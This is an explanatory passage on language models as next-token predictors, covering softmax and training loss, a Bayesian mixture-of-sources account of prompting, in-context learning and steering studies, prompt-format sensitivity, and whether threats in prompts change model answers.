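# Language models as next-token predictors: how prompts and threats change what they write

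## What a language model computes

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is a likely next word and "of" an unlikely one. To answer a question or write an essay, the system repeats this step, adding a piece of text each time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their answers this way.

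The text that a user gives a language model is the prompt, and small changes in its wording can change the answer. Some users add threats. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2025 that models tend to do better if people threaten them. Threats raise three separate questions: whether they change what a model writes, whether they make the answer better, and whether any change comes from patterns in the text that the model learned from. The answers all depend on what the model computes when it receives a prompt.

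### From guessing letters to neural networks

The first studies of text prediction tested people. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, asked a volunteer to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, revealing the correct letter after each guess. In one run the volunteer guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, including spaces. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a second version the volunteer kept guessing until the character was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 characters.

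Shannon also varied how much of the text the guesser could see. With no letters known, the best guess is a space, which is right about 18 times in 100. The first guess was right 36 times in 100 with two letters known, and 80 times in 100 with a hundred known. In Shannon's analysis, an ideal predictor guesses letters in order of conditional probability, meaning how often each one follows the exact letters before it. Shannon proved that extra context never lowers such a predictor's average chance of success.

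Fred Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" while working on speech recognition between 1975 and 1985, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The group used n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word by counting how often it followed the previous few words in a large body of text. *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (2016) describes smoothed versions of such counts as the traditional approach to language modeling. Counting fails for long contexts because most of them occur only once or never. A neural network, a large adjustable formula with many numerical weights, can treat similar contexts similarly even without an exact match. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a neural language model in 2003. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, followed in 2017, and around 2019 researchers found that they could simply type a question and let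 the model continue the text.

### Tokens and the chain rule

Current models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Most English tokens correspond to whole words, often with the space attached. Models split words in other languages into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

Given a probability for each next token, the probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule:

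$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots P(w_T \mid w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given all the earlier ones. This rule follows from probability theory and requires no assumptions about language. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) adds a final factor, the probability that the text ends after its last token, so that the model defines a probability distribution over finite texts of every length.

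In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for", and "the" then has a probability of 0.77 after "all". The probability of "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as more tokens are added. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Since any particular long answer is extremely improbable, the useful comparison is how much more probable it is after one prompt than after another.

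A prompt enters this formula in every factor. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, writes the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $M$ is the model's next-token distribution, $H$ is the length of the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. A sentence added to $x$ can thus shift the first token of the answer and also the two-hundredth. Rege pictures generation as a walk down a tree, with a branch for every possible token at every point. A small shift near the root matters a good deal on this picture, since an answer that opens with "Sorry" goes down a different branch from one that opens with "Sure", and every later probability depends on the branch.

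### One step of generation

Jurafsky and Martin follow a question about the author of *The Origin of Species* through the whole process. Software first assembles the full text, including any standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, and cuts it into tokens. It replaces each token with a list of numbers (768 or 1,024 of them, say), and these lists pass through the layers of the network. What comes out at the end is one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

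$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that means "end of response".

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.107, gives the token probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation.

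| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is $e$ ≈ 2.72 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 2 higher is $e^2$ ≈ 7.39 times as probable.

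There are several ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each very unlikely, but together they are likely enough that sampling sometimes picks one and disrupts the sentence. A temperature below 1 is a common compromise because it shifts probability from the unlikely tokens to the most likely ones. As the temperature nears zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

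Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next, even though the probabilities haven't changed. A user who threatens a model once and gets a better answer therefore has little evidence that the threat helped. A fair test needs many draws from each version of the prompt, or a direct look at the probabilities.

### What training aims at

The network's weights start out random, and training sets them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The score for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example above at temperature 1, using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.41 if the true token was the first, 1.41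 if it was the second and 2.41 if it was the third. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss.

Training a model to reduce its average loss produces accurate probabilities, not just a preference for the most likely continuation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain angry sentence in the training text leads to an apology 70 per cent of the time and to a retort 30 per cent of the time. A model that gives the apology a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765, because its loss is large each time a retort appears. A model that gives it 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. The lowest possible average is 0.611, which occurs at a probability of exactly 0.7.

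The updates to the logits show the same balance. Training raises the apology's logit in proportion to 1 minus its predicted probability when the apology appears, and lowers it in proportion to that probability when the retort appears. If the apology appears 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, the increases average 0.7 × 0.3 and the decreases average 0.3 × 0.7, so they cancel.

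Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state the general result. For a given context, write $p^*$ for the true distribution of the next token in the training text and $p$ for the model's. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p^*(w)\log p(w) = H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, so training cannot reduce it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest only when $p = p^*$.

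Shannon used guessing games to estimate the entropy of English. If all 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits of uncertainty. Shannon estimated the true figure at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, based on guesses made with a hundred letters of context, so English text is mostly predictable from what came before.

A real model reaches the lowest possible loss only under conditions that no one fully meets. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard ones: enough training data, a network flexible enough to express the true distribution, and an optimisation procedure that finds the right weights. Saunshi and colleagues say that one cannot hope to reach the optimum in practice. They also show that a network which represents each context with fewer numbers than there are words in the vocabulary may be unable to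 match the true distribution exactly, even with the best possible weights.

The "true" distribution here describes the training text, so a likely continuation can still be factually wrong. If most pages that pose a certain riddle follow it with the wrong answer, predicting that answer minimises the loss. Similarly, a model that has fitted its training text well should continue a threatening passage with whatever tended to follow such passages in that text, whether careful work, panic or defiance.

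### Prompts unlike the training text

That last step has a gap, because the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues covers only contexts in the support of the training distribution, meaning those with some chance of occurring in it. Any other context has no true next-token distribution to match and adds nothing to the training loss. The model still produces probabilities for such a context, but the training objective does not constrain them.

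In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave it openings in which an a came after a b, such as "abaa", which can't occur in the training data, and checked whether it would still finish the string with equal numbers of a's and b's. It did so in 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with zero before training. They also trained two more models with an extra training signal, one to encourage this behaviour and one to discourage it. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely on those with the irregular openings. The researchers attribute the 43.7 per cent to inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network design and training method to favour some generalisations over others.

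Rare prompts raise nearly the same problem as impossible ones. A context that makes up a billionth of the training text contributes about a billionth of the average loss, so a model can handle it badly and still have a nearly optimal average loss. Reizinger and colleagues proved a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In the idealised setting they studied, for any model with this ability, and however close a fit to the training distribution is required, there is another model that fits that closely but lacks the ability on long enough prompts.

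How much of this applies to a real chatbot depends on what counts as "unlike". *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines the support as the set of text openings that occurred in pretraining, and defines a measure of uncertainty that grows with distance from that set. By this standard, nearly every long prompt is new, including ordinary ones that models handle well. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) instead calls a prompt unsupported if the process that generated the training text had zero probability of producing it. Nobody can check this for a real model, because even the complete training corpus, which is rarely public, would only show whether the prompt happened to appear in it.

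A message that threatens to unplug a chatbot unless it sorts a spreadsheet correctly probably has no exact match on the web, but the web contains plenty of related text, such as angry emails, ransom notes and scripts of films about robots. The model's response depends on which of these the network treats as similar to the threat. The loss function does not determine that, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

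### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since on the web one exercise often follows another.

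Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but it counts only the tokens of the response. In later stages, developers use reward to raise the probability of answers that people or automatic checks prefer and lower that of others. The assistant's probabilities are therefore no longer simply estimates of which token would come next in web text. The assistant still generates text one token at a time.

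### A chat is one long text

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, even though the screen shows an exchange between two parties. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, explains that chat models, like other next-token predictors, "continue a sequence of tokens", and that special marker tokens show where each turn begins and ends. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

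OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for its gpt-oss models. For the question "What is 2 + 2?" the input starts with a marker that opens a message, followed by the word "user", a marker that opens the content, the question and a marker that closes the message. The input ends with a second opening marker and the word "assistant". The model then writes a short passage labelled as reasoning, the answer, and a token at which the software stops generating. When the user asks something else, the software normally removes the old reasoning, adds the new question to the remaining text and sends all of it through the network again.

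A company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, come before the user's first message in the same sequence of tokens. OpenAI's format ranks the roles, so the system's text should prevail over the user's if they conflict. This ranking works only to the extent that training has made the model's probabilities respond to the markers that identify each role.

If a user adds "get this wrong and I will delete you" to a question, the software converts the threat into a few extra tokens between the same two markers as the question. Only the words themselves identify it as a threat. The model uses these tokens in calculating every token of its answer. They also stay in the text for later turns, where they can affect replies to unrelated questions. The threat doesn't change the network's weights, so it has no effect after the conversation ends unless the software saves the text and adds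 it to a later prompt.

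## How a prompt changes the probabilities

A text that begins "Preheat the oven" is probably a recipe, and a model has to account for that somehow to predict the next words well. Many researchers therefore treat a prompt as evidence about its source, meaning the hidden kind of document, author or situation that the text could have come from. If threats are more common in some sources than others, adding one changes which sources are probable, which can change the probability of a good answer.

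### The mixture formula

Suppose that the training text comes from many sources, and write $s$ for any one of them. The probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, s)$$

$P(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt comes from source $s$, and $P(y \mid x, s)$ is the probability that this source would continue the prompt with $y$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each source:

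$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s)\,P(x \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,P(x \mid s')}$$

The prior $P(s)$ is the source's share of all text, regardless of the prompt. The likelihood $P(x \mid s)$ is how often the source produces this prompt.

Both equations follow from the rules of probability, so they hold for an ideal predictor of text from mixed sources. The predictor doesn't need a list of sources, because it only has to give the same probabilities as the sum. A trained network falls short of the ideal, and experiments are needed to measure how closely it follows the equations.

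A source covers a whole exchange, such as the kind of forum thread where one person makes a threat and another replies. So the effect of a threat in a prompt depends on what sort of answer tends to appear in documents that contain similar threats.

### A threat as evidence

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two kinds of source. Careful sources have a prior of 0.3 and answer a certain kind of question correctly 90 per cent of the time. Careless sources have a prior of 0.7 and answer correctly 50 per cent of the time. Without a threat, the probability of a correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

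A threat that is four times as common in careless sources as in careful ones has a likelihood ratio of 1:4. Adding it to the prompt changes the odds of careful to careless from 3:7 to 3:28. The probability of a careful source drops to 3/31, or about 0.10, and accuracy falls to about 54 per cent. If the threat is instead four times as common in careful sources, the odds become 12:7 and accuracy rises to about 75 per cent.

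| Where the threat is more common | Probability of a careful source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No threat in the prompt | 0.30 | 62% |
| Four times as common in careless sources | 0.10 | 54% |
| Equally common in both | 0.30 | 62% |
| Four times as common in careful sources | 0.63 | 75% |

In this example, a threat's effect depends only on the ratio of its frequency in careful texts to its frequency in careless ones. A threat that appears in one per million careful texts and four per million careless texts has the same effect as one that appears in 1 per cent and 4 per cent of them. A real network may handle the rarer threat worse, because it was trained on few examples of it. However strongly a threat points to one source, accuracy in this example stays between 50 and 90 per cent, because those are the accuracies of the two sources.

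### When the threat changes how a source answers

The calculation assumed that each source answers equally well with or without a threat. The formula doesn't require this, since $P(y \mid x, s)$ also depends on the prompt $x$. People who are threatened may check their work or panic.

Suppose that after a threat the careful sources are right 85 per cent of the time instead of 90, and the careless ones 60 per cent instead of 50. If threats are equally common in both, the probability of each source stays the same and overall accuracy rises from 62 to 67.5 per cent. If threats are also four times as common in careless sources, overall accuracy is (3 × 0.85 + 28 × 0.60)/31, again about 62 per cent. Here the threat has changed both factors in the formula, but someone who measured only overall accuracy would not detect either change.

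An accuracy score can't show which part of the formula a threat has changed. The theory is also hard to refute, since some choice of sources and ratios will fit almost any result. To test it properly, a researcher needs to control the sources or make a prediction in advance.

### Inferring a task from examples

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built a case with known sources to explain in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, if a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. Lists like this are unusual, but short biographies often put a nationality after a name. A model can complete the list if the examples make "biography"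 the most probable source.

In their mathematical version, a hidden concept $\theta$ generates each training document. The concept fixes the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept $\theta$ relative to the right one, $\theta^*$, contains the factor

$$\exp(n\, r_n), \qquad r_n = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

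The quantity $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If it settles at −0.5, ten examples multiply the wrong concept's weight by about 0.007 and twenty by about 0.00005.

The joins between examples complicate this. A biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the misleading evidence from its join. Longer examples help because they add informative tokens without adding joins. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution.

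To test this on real networks, Xie and colleagues made GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens drawn from five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training documents all came from one concept, so on this dataset the networks needed a mixture of concepts in training to learn from a prompt. Accuracy also did not rise when the training documents contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. Prompts built from concepts outside the training set failed too.

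The theory did not account for some results. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text, but the 16-layer model got 85 per cent of the prompts right and the 12-layer model 81 per cent. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some versions of the dataset, the model did worse with a few examples than with none, possibly because the odd format of the prompt interfered with its predictions.

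The theorem concerns a long run of examples that all point to one concept, whereas a threat is usually a single sentence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes more generally that the theorem doesn't prove that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language lead to Bayesian inference. Evidence about such prompts has to come from models trained on real text.

### Adding evidence in log-odds

With two sources, Bayes' rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of its opposite:

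$$\log\frac{P(s_1 \mid x)}{P(s_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)} + \log\frac{P(x \mid s_1)}{P(x \mid s_2)}$$

In log-odds, the prior and the evidence add. In the threat example, careful sources start at −0.85, and the threat adds 1.39 because it is four times as common in them as in other sources. The total of 0.54 corresponds to the probability of 0.63 in the table.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real model's answers add up this way. Most of the data were yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The answers in each set fit one persona, a character whose way of writing the model can reproduce. The researchers put up to 128 questions with that persona's answers in the prompt, then measured the probability that the model's answer to a new question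 would also fit the persona.

They also used steering, which changes the output by adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between layers. To find the direction, they averaged the activations for texts that fit the persona, did the same for texts that don't, and subtracted one average from the other. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

$$\log o = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

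where $b$ is the starting value, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count, and a positive $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before. On this account steering changes the prior, while the examples are evidence.

Log-odds that rise steadily give a probability that follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The curve crosses 50 per cent where the log-odds are zero, which gives the number of examples needed to make the persona more likely than not:

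$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona's probability starts at about 2 per cent and reaches 50 per cent after 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds cuts the number of examples to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using only some of the steering strengths. For the remaining strengths, their predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five sets of questions. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97.

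These impressive figures are only limited evidence of Bayesian inference. For a question with two possible answers, the log-odds at temperature 1 are the difference between two logits. Any process in which examples and steering each add something to that difference would produce the same curve, even if it didn't involve weighing sources. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than single responses, and it covers only two alternatives at a time. The pattern didn't hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. The experiments didn't include threats.

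### Why small changes sometimes matter

Because the curve is S-shaped, a small change in wording can transform one answer and leave another unchanged. The table shows how the same evidence, a likelihood ratio of 4, affects different starting probabilities.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3 |
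| 50% | 80% | 30.0 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

A very small piece of evidence changes a probability $p$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent, so the same evidence changes the probability about 25 times as much at 50 per cent. A threat should hardly change the mixture when the prompt already makes the type of document obvious. For instance, a long technical specification may leave little doubt about what sort of reply comes next.

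The method of picking tokens can affect how much a change in probability alters the output. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so when there are two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 49 to 51 per cent can change the output every time, while raising it further to 99 per cent has no visible effect.

A network might also switch abruptly because it uses only the most probable source, instead of averaging over sources as the mixture formula does. In the threat example, such a network would be right 50 per cent of the time without a threat, because careless sources are more probable. A threat four times as common in careful sources as in careless ones would raise its accuracy directly to 90 per cent.

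Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, argued that GPT-3.5 selects one explanation for the text in its prompt. They showed the model increasingly long runs of coin flips that repeated a simple pattern and asked whether the process behind them was random. As the runs grew, its answers changed sharply from confident "random" to confident "non-random". When the model had to continue a sequence, it also switched from random-looking flips to repeating the pattern. The researchers took these jumps as a sign of selection. But later work on steering gets an S-shaped curve from ordinary updating of probabilities, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't show which process the model uses.

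### Departures from Bayes' rule

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A researcher gives a model 50 coin flips, notes its probability of heads for the next one, then lets it generate more flips and checks how often heads comes up later in the sequence. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the probability should stay the same on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it must hold for any Bayesian predictor that treats the flips as interchangeable.

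Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common at 100. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test with short written records of patients' symptoms. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

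The result rules out a particular kind of Bayesian predictor. It counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a model identifies a fixed source and sticks with it. But order often matters in real text, and a predictor that allowed for drift in a coin's bias would fail the same test while following Bayes' rule perfectly.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested was biased towards heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads made little difference, and it generally still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Showing the models actual flips worked much better. Three flips clearly improved their predictions, although 100 still didn't bring them all the way to the right probability.

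Gupta and colleagues studied how the models updated their probabilities by using a sequence of coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 per cent halfway through. Bayes' rule fitted the models' responses well once the researchers gave older flips less weight than recent ones. This suggests that the models' main error was in their starting probabilities, with a smaller error in how they weighted older flips.

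Later work found larger errors in the updates. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn. For a coin of unknown bias, the ideal estimate of the probability of heads after $t$ flips with $h$ heads is $(1+h)/(2+t)$, so 7 heads in 10 flips gives 0.67. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, and large ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

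In another of their tests, a patient's style of communication plays a role similar to a hidden source. A patient who reports the worst pain ever may be seriously ill or may tend to exaggerate. The larger models were better at inferring the patient's style, but they did not reliably use it to judge how urgent the case was, and they tended to push moderate cases towards the extremes. In terms of the mixture formula, a model can infer the source correctly and still give the wrong probabilities for what follows.

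The order of evidence can also distort a model's judgments. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged criminal cases over several rounds. Weak evidence presented after strong evidence sharply lowered the probability of conviction, and instructions to follow Bayes' rule did not remove this effect. Adding a sentence to a prompt can therefore weaken the effect of earlier sentences, even if it supports the same conclusion.

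Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating and ask how far the models fall short of it. They compared two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an ideal Bayesian predictor after 256 observations of a coin or of a process with four outcomes. The models' average loss was only 0.011 to 0.039 bits higher per prediction, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. The gap was wider, 0.13 to 0.39 bits, when the smaller model had to continue series of paired numbers, though it shrank as the model saw more data. A low average loss can hide large errors on particular prompts, so these results support the theory more as a rough description than as a guide to what one added sentence will do.

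Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user prefers and tries again, for five rounds. The ordinary version of Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, agreed with an ideal Bayesian adviser barely more often than the one time in three expected by chance. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69 per cent of the time, and one trained on the Bayesian adviser's recommendations agreed 84 per cent. Next-token prediction alone evidently doesn't ensure good updating on this task.

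The mixture formula may still be useful where it is only roughly right. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defends Bayesian models on these grounds and adds that a system's departures from them can be informative. For threats, the formula is most useful as a source of hypotheses about why a threat might help or harm, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

### Formatting that carries no meaning

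Some changes to a prompt affect the answer even though they seem to give no information about the text's source. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". They tried ten equivalent formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points in one case with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem.

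Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the formats that worked well for one model and those that worked well for another, so much of the effect of formatting probably comes from quirks of each network. Tidy formatting might be more common in careful sources, which would explain the effect under the mixture formula, but then models trained on broadly similar text should do well with the same formats.

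A threat adds tokens to a prompt, and often capital letters and exclamation marks too. If harmless changes of format typically change accuracy by several points, a gain of a few points after a threat may have nothing to do with the threat's meaning. A fair test of threats therefore also needs control prompts with neutral additions of similar length and style.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replied that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many studies accept an answer only in a fixed form, or compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of letting the model write a reply. Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 differently worded templates and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under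 the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the new scoring, the standard deviation was half a point.

In the same study, human judges checked the replies to 50 questions from each of six tests. Overall, 73 per cent of questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52 per cent did. So average accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change, as long as gains and losses roughly cancel. One possible reason for the lower figure is that a hard question is more likely to leave two answers close to even, where the S-shaped curve is steepest. A user who adds a threat to a single hard question and gets a better answer may be seeing this instability.

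*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that the template around a question typically influences the logits more than the question itself does. Accuracy can still hold steady, because a large shift in logits doesn't always change which answer ranks highest. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those with supervised fine-tuning, such as instruction tuning, were less sensitive. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Results from small or old models may therefore overstate how much wording matters in current ones.

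### What a prompt cannot bring about

A prompt does not change the network's weights, so it can only produce probabilities that those weights allow. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) explored these limits on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They chose a target next-token distribution and used an optimisation program to search for a five-token prompt that would make the model produce it. They measured the remaining gap between the target and the model's distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

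Target distributions with very low entropy, where nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens, were easy to reach, as were those with very high entropy, where the probability is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. Targets between these extremes were hardest, though they were easier if a few tokens had far higher probabilities than the rest. Distributions produced by a language model, even a different one, were easier to reach than artificial ones with the same entropy.

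The researchers also let the program use "soft" prompts, lists of numbers that replace token representations and need not match any real token. These came closer to the targets than real tokens did but still missed some of them. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists, and most of the targets were arbitrary distributions that no user would want. Still, even a prompt built for the purpose, with no need to make sense, often fails to produce a chosen set of probabilities.

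Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks with random weights, which had never seen any text. Targets of intermediate entropy were again the hardest, so this pattern must come from the design of the network.

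## Simulated speakers and their emotions

The sources in the mixture formula are often people. A furious customer and a polite one may both describe a broken kettle, and the probable next words depend on which one is writing. To predict such text well, a model has to estimate what the writer believes, wants and feels. A threat could change an answer by changing that estimate, since the model would then be predicting the words of someone under threat.

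### Inferring the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text arguing that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so general knowledge about vegetables is little help in predicting how the argument continues. The model has to predict what else a person with this belief would believe.

Andreas borrows a standard account of action from philosophy to describe how text comes about. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. These lead to an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$:

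$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The training text contains only the utterances, but the same beliefs and desires shape a whole document, so a model that infers something about them from the first half can predict the second half better. Andreas mentions in a footnote that real writing also depends on emotion, which this scheme leaves out.

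To test the idea, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author. A small network trained on these articles then generated new ones. About 31 per cent of the new articles fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. The network had learned to tell the kinds of author apart just by predicting text. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's internal numbers halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind, 89 per cent of the output was of that kind.

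Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 internal units indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable. Holding that unit at a high value made the network write positive reviews, and holding it at a low value made it write negative ones.

Another of Andreas's cases is closer to a threat. Lin and colleagues asked models questions whose most common answer on the web is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, but the helpful one included truthful answers to other questions, so the result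 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from naming the professor.

### Simulators and role play

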